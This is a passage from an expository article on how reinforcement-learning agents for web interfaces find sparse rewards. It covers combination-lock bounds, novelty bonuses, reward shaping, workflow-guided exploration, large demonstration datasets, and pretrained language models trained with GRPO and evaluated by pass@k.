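Reinforcement learning added 10 points and cloning added 4, but reinforcement learning started from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. It did worst on keyboard tasks and on compound tasks, which combine several operations. The number of possible sequences grows fastest in those tasks, so rewards were probably too rare for A3C to learn much. The experiment is good evidence that the method can improve a policy that sometimes succeeds, but much weaker evidence that it could learn to fill in a long form from scratch.

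### Combination locks

Researchers often study exploration with an artificial problem called a combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the agent moves along a chain of states and has two actions in each. The good action leads to the next state and the bad one leads to a dead end. The agent gets a reward only after H good actions in a row. If it explores with random actions, it needs on the order of 2^H episodes, which is about a million for H = 20. A smarter search can sometimes avoid this exponential growth.

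An algorithm called UCB-VI does much better. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate where each action leads. It then adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried and plans a route towards them, so on the lock it can return to the furthest state it has reached and try the other action there. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with H and the numbers of states and actions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* likewise notes that older exploration algorithms can solve its chain with polynomially many samples, so the vanishing gradient limits policy gradient methods but not all learning methods.

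UCB-VI works here because the agent can tell which state it is in, so reaching a new state confirms that the last action was good. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a lock without this confirmation. For the first m − 1 steps of an m-step episode, the agent always gets the same dummy observation and no reward. It learns nothing until the end, so it needs on the order of A^(m−1) episodes.

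Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove a lower bound that applies to every possible algorithm. Take any episode length H, any number of actions K of at least 2, and any error ε between 0 and √(1/8), which is about 0.35. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each algorithm, there is an environment with 2H states, and a set of K^H policies, for which:

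if T ≤ c · K^H / ε², then P(the chosen policy is within ε of the best in the set) ≤ 2/3

Here T is the number of episodes the algorithm has collected and c is a positive constant. The agent cannot see the environment's true state, and the policies in the set choose each action from the current observation alone. The agent gets essentially no feedback along the way, so the algorithm has to consider each of the K^H paths independently. The environment in the proof is otherwise simple, with deterministic state changes and very few distinct observations.

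This worst-case result means that no algorithm can handle every environment of this kind efficiently, but ordinary websites may not be this difficult. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give conditions under which learning takes far fewer episodes. The current observation must be enough to predict the best achievable future reward, the learner must have a set of candidate functions that includes the correct predictor, and the states must change deterministically. Their algorithm then needs on the order of M · K² · H⁶ · log N / ε³ episodes, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step and N is the number of candidate functions.

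For ten steps with 1,200 actions each, K²H⁶ is about 10¹², while K^H is about 6 × 10³⁰. For three steps, both are between 1 and 2 billion, so the saving is large only on longer tasks. The algorithm also has to go through all the candidate functions one by one, which is impractical for a neural network.

With software, unlike a physical lock, a designer can save the state of a virtual machine and restart episodes from the middle of a task. This can help a great deal if the saved states are close to the goal. But *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a lock on which such restarts do not make learning efficient. Its hidden key of √H binary digits repeats throughout the episode, and the number of episodes needed to guess the key grows exponentially with √H.

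Some progress on the library form is visible and some is hidden. Clicking "Renew" opens a new page, which an algorithm like UCB-VI could use to guide exploration. The card number is a combination lock if the site gives the same error message for every wrong number, and no exploration method can then narrow down the 10 billion possibilities. The agent has to get the number from its instructions, which means learning to copy text from them into the form.

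### Bonuses for exploration

An entropy bonus is a common way to encourage exploration. It rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions, which helps keep it from settling too early on a mediocre one. At each observation, the bonus is proportional to −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o), which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. But even the strongest entropy bonus only produces uniform guessing, which still has a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of getting three exact clicks right.

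Novelty bonuses give the agent something to learn from before it finds the real reward. The agent trains on e + βi, where e is the reward from the environment, i measures how new the observation is, and β sets the weight of the bonus. In a small environment, i can be 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited that state.

Exact counts are of little use when the observation is an image, because two screens are rarely identical. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces them with pseudo-counts. A model estimates how probable each screen is from the screens the agent has already seen. If seeing a screen once more raises its estimated probability by a tenth of its value, its pseudo-count, N, is about 10. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and about 0.005 after a hundred.

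The pseudo-counts led to quick progress on several Atari games, with the largest gains on Venture and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid hazards to reach a key before scoring any points, so random play almost never earns a reward.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measured novelty by prediction error instead. One network was trained to predict the output of another with fixed, random weights. The error is small on familiar kinds of screens and large on new ones, so it can serve as a bonus reward for exploration. With this bonus, the agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations and occasionally completed the first level.

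These results were hard to compare because the researchers had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) therefore combined several bonuses with the same algorithm, a form of Q-learning called Rainbow, and trained each agent for 200 million frames. They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action some fraction of the time.

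On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy exploration performed poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and one pseudo-count method reached 5,000. On five of six hard games, however, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, and on easier games pseudo-counts usually lowered the score. The comparison is a little unfair to Burda and colleagues' method because it left out other techniques that had been important to their result. It is still a good reason to doubt that a bonus that succeeds on one famous game will work elsewhere.

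Random changes in the environment also make exploration harder. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added noise to Montezuma's Revenge by varying the chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. All the exploration methods performed similarly on the standard game, but a count-based bonus did better than random network distillation at the higher noise levels.

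Novelty bonuses probably work less well on websites than in Atari games, because advertisements, clocks and search results keep changing and links lead to an almost endless supply of new pages. Typing also creates new screens. An agent could enter about 200 billion eight-letter strings in the name box, and each would earn much the same bonus, even though only one is the cardholder's name. An agent can also earn the bonus by triggering an error message or deleting a file.

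A designer could ignore superficial changes by counting page addresses instead of screens. But an empty form and a completed one often have the same address, so this count would miss most of the progress on the library form. A better count would treat two screens as the same only if they are equally useful for the task, but judging that already requires some understanding of the task.

### Rewards for partial progress and easier tasks

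Reward shaping confirms correct steps by rewarding them before the task is complete. On the library form, the designer could award 0.2 for reaching the renewal page, 0.2 for entering the right name, 0.2 for entering the right card number and the rest for submitting the form. The agent can then learn each part separately, but finding the card number still takes a long search unless correct digits also earn partial credit.

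The designer has to know the correct steps in advance and write a program that checks for them, which is a lot of work across thousands of tasks. A careless reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. If the agent gets 0.2 every time it opens the renewal page, it may learn to go back and forth between that page and the home page. Deducting the 0.2 when the agent leaves the page removes that loophole.

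An alternative is to start with shorter tasks, as Zaremba and Sutskever did with their tapes. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, analyses this approach on a combination lock with T steps and two actions. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^T samples to solve the full lock directly. If the agent first solves a one-step lock, then a two-step lock, and so on, each new lock adds only one unknown step, and the total grows roughly as 2T³. For T = 20, that is 16,000 samples instead of about a million, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

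Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared easier tasks with more elaborate training methods. They used a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but chose a task at which it never succeeded. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and it was rewarded only for a correct path.

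A variant of GRPO had a success rate of zero, as did three methods that seemed better suited to the problem. One gave credit to individual steps, another rewarded progress as judged by a second model, and the third encouraged the model to get at least one of several attempts right. On a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, the model learned the task with all four methods.

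The method that gave credit to individual steps failed because it judged a step by whether attempts continuing from that point succeeded more often than before, and no attempt ever succeeded. When the second model could already solve the task, the progress rewards did give about 50 to 60% of steps a non-zero score, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the second model was too different from the one they were training.

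Adding easier graphs to the training data worked without changing the GRPO variant. When half the examples had five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the large graph too, but the choice of easier graphs mattered. When they had two branches of five nodes, the model often checked only two branches even on the large graph. When they had five branches of two nodes, the model could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, so results may differ on other tasks. For the library form, practice on a page with a single "Renew" button might likewise teach an agent to click the only button it sees, which would help little on a page with a thousand elements.

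## How far did demonstrations and guided exploration get?

A recording of a person filling in the library form correctly is a complete, rewarded episode of a kind that random search almost never finds. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried several ways of using such recordings, or other knowledge of the right answer, to help policies find rewards.

### Copying recorded actions

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use a demonstration. It adjusts θ to maximize

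Σ log π(aₜ* | oₜ*; θ)

where oₜ* is the screen that a person saw at step t and aₜ* is what the person did. The gradient is the one REINFORCE would compute for an episode with a reward of 1, except that a person chose the actions. The policy therefore learns from the very first example, without any search.

But the recordings only cover screens that people reached. After a mistake, the policy may reach a screen unlike any in its training data, where its next action is little better than a guess. A policy that is right 95% of the time at each step and never recovers from an error completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

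With few demonstrations, the policy also overfits. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, cloned policies from 10 demonstrations per task and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. On a page with many checkboxes, the policy tended to press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every demonstration included "Submit" while the boxes to tick differed each time. It also sometimes ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

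### Workflow-guided exploration

Liu and colleagues proposed using demonstrations to narrow the search instead of copying them. Their method turns each recorded action into a set of looser descriptions of it. If someone clicked "Renew" on the library's home page, the descriptions might include "click any link", "click an element with the text 'Renew'" and "click something near the opening hours". A workflow is a sequence of these descriptions, one per step. The program generates all candidate workflows automatically and adds shortcuts that skip steps, in case the person clicked something by accident.

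Some descriptions are too loose to help, and others fit only the page in the recording. An exploration policy learns which ones to use. It picks a demonstration d whose goal had the same fields as the current one, and at each step t it samples a description z with probability

π_w(z | d, t) ∝ exp(ψ_{z,t,d})

where each ψ is a single adjustable number. It then picks at random among the actions that fit the description. A form of REINFORCE raises ψ for descriptions that led to a reward. The formula contains no observation, so this policy chooses its descriptions without looking at the page. That makes it too crude to do most tasks reliably, but it has few parameters and learns quickly.

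Suppose the library form takes four actions and each page has 100 elements. There are then 100⁴, or 100 million, possible sequences. If the workflow leaves 5 candidates at each step, only 5⁴ = 625 remain. A policy that guesses at random among these succeeds about once in 625 episodes, if the right element is always one of the five. Finding good workflow descriptions takes some extra episodes.

Every successful episode goes into a buffer, which supplies training data for a second policy. This policy is a neural network that, unlike the first, takes the page as input, including how its elements are nested and which ones are close together. It trains on both the stored successes and its own attempts, and its own successes also go into the buffer. It never trains on the demonstrations, so it has less opportunity to overfit to them.

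The table shows success rates on some of the harder tasks, with 10 demonstrations for each method.

| Task | Most steps needed | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Exploration policy alone | Neural policy trained with workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 13 | 0% | 43% | 84% |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Fill in a form whose layout changes | 4 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
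| Carry out a request in an e-mail inbox | 4 | 43% | 3% | 99% |
| Act on a given number of matching posts | 12 | 2% | 3% | 42% |
| Act on every matching post | 12 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In the inbox task, an exploration policy that succeeded 3% of the time was enough to train a neural policy that succeeded 99% of the time. In the last task, the exploration policy never succeeded, so the neural policy had no successes to learn from. Workflows greatly reduce the search, but exploration can still fail on long tasks.

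The paper's best-known claim is that its method is over 100 times more sample-efficient than behavioural cloning, where the samples are demonstrations. On several of the hardest tasks, workflows with 10 demonstrations beat cloning followed by reinforcement learning with 1,000 demonstrations. The 100-fold figure does not count practice episodes, which both methods also need.

Liu and colleagues also tested their agent on a copy of Alaska Airlines' mobile flight-search page, which had over 200 elements. A typical episode took at least 11 actions, and a random agent had less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of earning any reward. With one demonstration, their agent earned an average reward of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for the system of Shi and colleagues, which used about 80 demonstrations. The reward gave partial credit for correct fields, so 0.97 is not a success rate. On a harder version with more fields,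 their agent earned 0.86 with 10 demonstrations.

Some of the saving came from knowledge that the researchers built in. They wrote the description language using terms suited to web pages, such as "near", "same row" and "has this tag", and they let the agent type only text that appeared in its goal. They used only the 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks that fitted these restrictions, added harder tasks of their own, and released the collection as MiniWoB++.

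### Curricula and generated instructions

The main alternative was to make the task easier at first. In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) used Q-learning with a neural network to train an agent on a flight-booking form with fields for origin, destination and date. With over 700 airports, the form allowed more than 14 million different instructions, so an agent could practise only a tiny fraction of them. The researchers tried several ways to help the agent learn.

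Two of them were curricula. In the first, a program that had the right answers filled in part of the form before the agent took over. It completed each element with a probability that started high (0.85, for example) and fell gradually to zero. In the second, the agent started from an empty form but at first had to get only a few elements right, and that number grew during training.

Another aid was reward shaping. After each action, the training program compared the page with the correctly completed form and rewarded the agent for any increase in the share of matching elements. Each correct field earned a third of the total reward, and clearing one subtracted the same amount.

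The researchers also generated new instructions. A simple program filled in the form at random, and a second network, the instructor, inferred an instruction that matched the result. If the program chose Boston, Denver and 4 May, the instructor would write a request for that flight. The agent then practised following the request, with the completed form as its goal. Writing an instruction to match a completed form is much easier than following an instruction, and the instructor got every field right 96% of the time.

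None of this worked until the network also received a direct measure of how many words each page element shared with the instruction.

| Training aids | Success on the flight form |
|---|---|
| None, or any one alone | 0% |
| Word matching and either curriculum | Over 90% |
| Generated instructions with denser rewards | 99% |
| Word matching and denser rewards | 100% |

With word matching alone, the agent learned to press "Submit" immediately. Each step reduced the reward slightly, and failure reduced it by 1 however long the attempt took, so failing quickly was the best result the agent had found. Without the step penalty, it either did the same or clicked at random until time ran out.

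The aids replaced human demonstrations with a program that had the answer. That is reasonable on a practice page, where the designer already has the answer, but an ordinary website does not supply one. The flight task also covered only the first page of the original MiniWoB++ version, in which the agent must then choose a flight from the results.

Demonstrations still made learning faster on some tasks. On one that involved clicking the right slice of a pie menu, workflow-guided exploration reached 52% after 13,000 training steps. Gur and colleagues' network took 31,000 steps to reach the same level, but it reached 100% after 175,000.

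A better network could solve many of these pages without demonstrations or curricula. *DOM-Q-NET* (Jia, Kiros and Ba, 2019) reduced the number of estimates that Q-learning has to compare at each step. A page with 60 elements and an instruction with 18 words gives over 1,000 combinations of element and word. The network scored the elements, the words and the choice between clicking and typing separately, then added the three scores for each combination, so it had to estimate only 80 scores. It solved most of the tasks it used from Liu and colleagues' set, and also a date-picking task that earlier systems had failed even with demonstrations. Good results on MiniWoB therefore do not show that demonstrations were necessary there, since many of its tasks are small enough for a well-designed agent to find the reward by itself.

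### Practice pages that adapt to the agent

These agents practised on the same kinds of page they were tested on. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) argued that nobody can record demonstrations for every website, especially because sites change often. They trained a second network, the generator, to build practice sites from 40 common parts, such as text boxes, menus and product lists.

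The researchers trained two agents on each site and rewarded the generator for the gap between the better score and the average of the two, because a generator rewarded only for making an agent fail would build impossible sites. A large gap indicates that one agent can handle the site and the other still has to learn it. They also penalized the generator for adding parts when both agents were failing. The agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on the easiest versions of some test sites, which they had never seen.

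*Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) made the rule for difficulty more explicit. If the best agent succeeded on a site with N parts, the generator received a reward of N/N_max, where N_max is the largest number of parts allowed. If the best agent failed, the generator received a penalty of the same size. Agents trained this way completed 92% to 98% of tasks on five test sites, which covered logging in, addresses, payment, flights and shopping. Agents trained with a curriculum adapted from the 2018 work, which added parts on a fixed schedule, completed 0% to 3%, because the sites became harder regardless of how well the agent was doing.

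The five test sites used the same 40 parts as the practice sites, so the agents had already met every part. The researchers then trained agents on about 3,500 parts from 200 real websites and tested them on pages built from held-back real sites. Success ranged from 63% on one of the login levels to 9% on the hardest payment pages. When tested on the hand-made parts instead, these agents succeeded 90% of the time on address forms but 0% on a simple MiniWoB task that requires typing a word into a box. The agents had learned to combine familiar parts much better than to recognize new ones.

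### 2.4 million demonstrations

In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) returned to combining cloning with reinforcement learning, which had scored poorly in the original MiniWoB experiment. They suspected that the main problem had been a lack of data, so they paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 MiniWoB++ tasks. These took about 6,300 hours, compared with 17 in the original experiment. On average, there were about 23,000 demonstrations per task, and each lasted around nine seconds.

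Their agent used a mouse and keyboard, as the people did. It received the instruction, a small image of the page and the text of the page's elements. At each step it chose one of ten types of action, such as moving the pointer, clicking or pressing a key. For pointer actions it also chose a point on a 51-by-51 grid. Unlike an agent that can only select elements, it could drag objects and highlight text.

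The researchers trained one network from scratch on all the tasks together, using cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time and with equal weight, instead of cloning first. Cloning moved the policy towards actions that people took, so that it sometimes earned a reward. Reinforcement learning trained it on the screens that its own actions produced, including those that followed its mistakes.

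The full agent, which combined cloning with reinforcement learning, matched the human score on average across the tasks. Either method alone did much worse. Cloning averaged only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with all the data. The table gives average scores for a few tasks.

| Task | People | Cloning only | Cloning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
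| Book a flight, including the choice of flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Act on every matching post | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Tick many named boxes | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Copy and paste, harder version | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Find and delete a file from a command line | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Moving items | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The agent matched people on average, but it did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. People did badly on the moving items, probably because of network delay, and the agent's high score there helps offset its failure at the command line. The researchers could not explain that failure, since the agent managed other tasks that required pressing individual keys.

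The extra data helped most on tasks where workflow-guided exploration had found no successes. The score for acting on every matching post, for example, rose from 0 to 0.75. But on the task of ticking many boxes, workflow-guided exploration had scored 0.84 with 10 demonstrations, while the agent trained on the larger dataset scored 0.71. A well-chosen restriction on the search can therefore help as much as thousands of recordings on a task that suits it. With the larger dataset, though, a single agent could learn nearly all of the 104 tasks without anyone designing restrictions for them.

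Performance kept improving with more data, up to the full dataset. With a thousandth of it, or about six hours, the agent overfitted quickly and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers could do only one training run for each condition, so small differences between results may be due to chance.

### Choosing text instead of writing it

The main experiment made exploration easier because the agent did not have to compose text. For each task, the environment gave the agent a dictionary of the text strings it would need, and one action typed a whole string. On the library form, the dictionary would contain the cardholder's name and the card number, so the agent would choose between two entries instead of finding one ten-digit number among 10 billion. Earlier systems had similar help, as they could type only words or values from the instruction. Humphreys and colleagues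 say they supplied the dictionary to avoid having to learn text generation from sparse rewards.

Another agent, trained without the dictionary, could still fill in forms and still beat the best earlier results, so the dictionary was not essential to the overall result. The agent had learned from the human recordings to highlight text in the instruction with the mouse and drag it into the box. This only works if the exact text is already on the screen, so the agent could not use it to compose new text.

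In one task, the agent did type character by character. It had to reproduce a short code and learned to use a separate key for each letter and digit. It scored 0.60, compared with 0.86 for people. Again, the code was in the page text given to the agent.

In other tests, removing the text of the page's elements cut performance by 75%, while removing the image did much less harm. Some tasks about shapes were still possible without the image because MiniWoB++ lists the shapes in the page's code. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, but it depended on a clean description of the page that many desktop programs do not provide. Replacing the mouse and keyboard with direct actions on elements also lowered the score, but that comparison is less informative because the human recordings did not fit the new actions.

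### From practice pages to other websites

Humphreys and colleagues describe the demonstrations as a one-time cost, and argue that developing a method that needs less data could easily cost more. This is persuasive for a fixed set of tasks, but at the same rate each new task would take about 60 hours of recording, and a redesigned site might require repeating some of it. The amount of recording stays manageable only if skills carry over from one task to another.

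There was some evidence that practice on one task helps agents learn others. An agent trained on all 104 tasks learned faster than separate agents given the same amount of practice on each task. Jia and colleagues had already seen this on a smaller scale: one agent learned nine tasks from about 63,000 frames of experience, while nine separate agents needed 127,000. Both experiments measured how quickly agents learned tasks they were practising. Succeeding on an unfamiliar site is harder, and the low scores on pages built from real websites suggest that agents were still far from doing so in 2022.

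MiniWoB++ also leaves out much of what makes ordinary software difficult. Its pages are tiny, its instructions mostly follow templates, and a program scores every attempt immediately. Liu and colleagues collected paraphrases of e-mail requests, and their agent handled 93% of new ones correctly, but the requests still involved only a few known operations.

Language was probably the largest gap. Humphreys and colleagues' agent had a vocabulary of 370 words and assigned any other word to one of 1,000 shared slots, so two unrelated words could produce the same input. It had to learn what each word meant from clicks and rewards. If the library changed its link from "Renew" to "Extend your membership", nothing in that training would connect the two phrases, whereas a language model's pretraining text usually includes both in similar contexts.

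## What changes when training starts from a pretrained language model?

A pretrained language model already has much of the knowledge that Humphreys and colleagues' agent had to pick up from clicks and rewards. Pretraining adjusts a network's parameters θ to maximize

Σ log p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁; θ)

where w₁, w₂, … are the successive tokens of a huge collection of text. This has the same form as behavioural cloning, except that the demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text. Their writing includes help pages, the source code of websites and forum posts explaining which button to press. After an instruction to renew a library card, a model that predicts such text well should therefore give "click 'Renew'" a much higher probability than "click 'Opening hours'", before it has received a single reward.

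Pretraining also helps with typing. Names and numbers often recur within a document, so a model that predicts text learns to copy them. If it copies each digit of the card number correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets all ten digits right 99% of the time, whereas random typing on the digit keys succeeds once in 10 billion attempts.

Most leading agents for graphical interfaces now start from a model pretrained on text and images, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Developers then train the model further with policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO.

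### How often the first attempts succeed

Under GRPO, a group scored pass or fail teaches the policy something only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed in this way is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table shows this for the library form with groups of 16. The second column is how often the policy must choose correctly at each of the form's four steps to reach the success rate in the first column.

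| Success rate | Right action at each step | Chance of a mixed group | Attempts needed for 35 mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3.2% | 0.0016% | 35 million |
| 1% | 32% | 15% | 3,800 |
| 30% | 74% | 99.7% | 560 |

A policy that picks at random from 1,000 elements is right 0.1% of the time at each step, so it does far worse than even the first row. From the first row to the second, the policy becomes ten times as likely to act correctly at each step, and its success rate rises by a factor of 10,000. Pretraining only has to make the agent succeed often enough to learn the rest from rewards.

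Longer tasks require a more capable starting model. Hu and colleagues say that typical interface tasks take 50 to 200 steps, with a reward only at the end. If a single mistake ruins the attempt, a model must choose the right action 91% of the time at each step to succeed in 1% of attempts at a 50-step task, and 98% of the time to succeed in 30%.

The figure of 35 groups in the last column comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In these games, a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle, as a key opens a chest, but sometimes it has stopped working and the player has to switch to another. The researchers varied the games in the training text to control how often a model tried switching before it received any rewards.

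They then trained the models with GRPO. Most runs learned to switch tools either for every obstacle tested or for none. Of 210 runs, 53 learned all nine rules and 138 learned none. The best predictor of the outcome was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and won, which the researchers could calculate before training. One run in ten learned to switch when this number was about 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

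When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced its probability by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. But at 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as many attempts, almost exactly as the count predicted.

These models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and its training settings. The last column of the table is therefore only a rough guide to what a web agent would need.

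### Universe in hindsight

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called his own work on Universe "way too early". His project had been an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He said that an agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds too few rewards to learn from, however much computing power it uses. The agents of the time, he said, lacked the "power of representation" that a network gains from pretraining. Developers now build computer-use agents on top of language models.

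A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in a network. In a good representation, labels with similar meanings produce similar patterns, so what a policy learns about one label carries over to the others.

The earlier experiments mostly support his view. Agents without a language model could do well on the tiny pages of MiniWoB++, but Gur and colleagues' agents did much worse when they encountered unfamiliar elements from real websites.

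OpenAI's ChatGPT agent team described a similar order of work in a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Casey Chu said a model has to manage "a basic completion of tasks" before reinforcement learning begins. His team had spent two or three years getting models to reason about a page and understand its visual elements.

The team then gave the model a virtual machine with a text browser, an ordinary browser, a command line and an image generator. They set it difficult tasks and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it which tool to use when. Edward Sun said this works reliably for any task whose result the team can grade. Isa Fulford called the scale of the training tasks "minuscule" compared with the pretraining data.

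Running the training was a large engineering problem. Sun described setting up hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, though Chu had earlier said "thousands of VMs, maybe". Training sometimes failed, and real websites went down or hit capacity limits.

Chu said scale was what had changed since World of Bits. He guessed that OpenAI now used about 100,000 times as much computing and training data, but said he didn't know the real multiplier. His guess covers pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't separate their contributions. Picking a date from a calendar was still difficult despite the greater scale. Fulford called it "the hardest task", although DOM-Q-NET had learned a small practice version of it in 2019.

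### New abilities or more frequent ones?

If the starting model has to succeed sometimes before training can work, reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. For a task with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, they make n attempts, count the successes c, and estimate

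pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k attempts out of n. They then average the results over all tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time at each of two tasks. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time at one task and never at the other. Averaged over both tasks, its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@64 has fallen to 50% because it can no longer do the second task.

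*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models at k = 1 but worse once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

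Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where a wrong argument can still end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On a school-level set, the starting model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one valid argument for 24 of them, so guessing seems to explain little of the result.

Pass@k at large values of k shows which successes are within reach of further training. A high pass@k doesn't make an agent useful by itself, because nobody would let an agent submit a library form 128 times to get one correct submission.

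None of these tasks involved software that responds while the model is working. Yue and colleagues suggest that this may be why they found no new abilities, and that interaction over several turns might produce them.

### Evidence from interactive tasks

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varied both how many attempts an agent got and how many searches it could make in each one. Some questions require two searches in order. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first has to find out who directed the film. If each attempt allows only one search, extra attempts can't replace the second search.

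The experiment compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 200 questions. One was trained to imitate expert solutions and the other was trained with GRPO. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Questions | Starting model | Copied expert solutions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
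| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged the set of questions the agent could solve, but their evidence is thin. On dependent searches, the GRPO model solved five questions that the starting model could not, and failed one that the starting model could solve. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics, which the training did not cover, it gained three questions and lost three. Its success rate on a single attempt at the dependent searches was also slightly lower than the starting model's (33.5% against 36.3%), which is odd because it was trained to succeed on each attempt.

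The difference between the two training methods is more convincing. On dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine questions that the copying model missed, and missed only one that the copying model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from programming over several turns, tool calls, database queries and a grid game. Unlike those in the study by Yue and colleagues, the trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as k increased. But with only a few turns per attempt, their lead shrank, and on some tasks the starting model did better.

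To find out why, the researchers put the same model, before and after training, in identical situations and compared its next actions. They also inserted a wrong action just beforehand to see how each version responded to a mistake.

| Measure | Programming | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better action, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose the better action, after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
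| Starting model completed the task after a mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model completed the task after a mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model's individual actions were no better on average, and much of its advantage came from recovering after errors. Recovery helps more on a website where a wrong click opens the wrong menu than on one where it submits the form.

On command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues also found that the starting model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained model's individual actions than to its own. But the probability of the trained model's successful episodes, including the reasoning text, was far higher under the trained model than under the starting model.

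Both findings can be true because small differences at each step compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and training raises the probability of the right action at each step from 0.5 to 0.9. The starting model completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, and the trained model completes it 12% of the time. In 64 attempts, the starting model will almost certainly never succeed, while the trained model will almost certainly succeed at least once. Pass@64 therefore shows a new ability, although training only raised the probability of actions that were already the most likely at each step.

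Much of the dispute thus depends on how rarely a model can succeed at a task and still count as able to do it. A language model gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any task it has the tools for. In practice, a small chance of success helps only if training finds a success within its budget.

### When the starting model never succeeds

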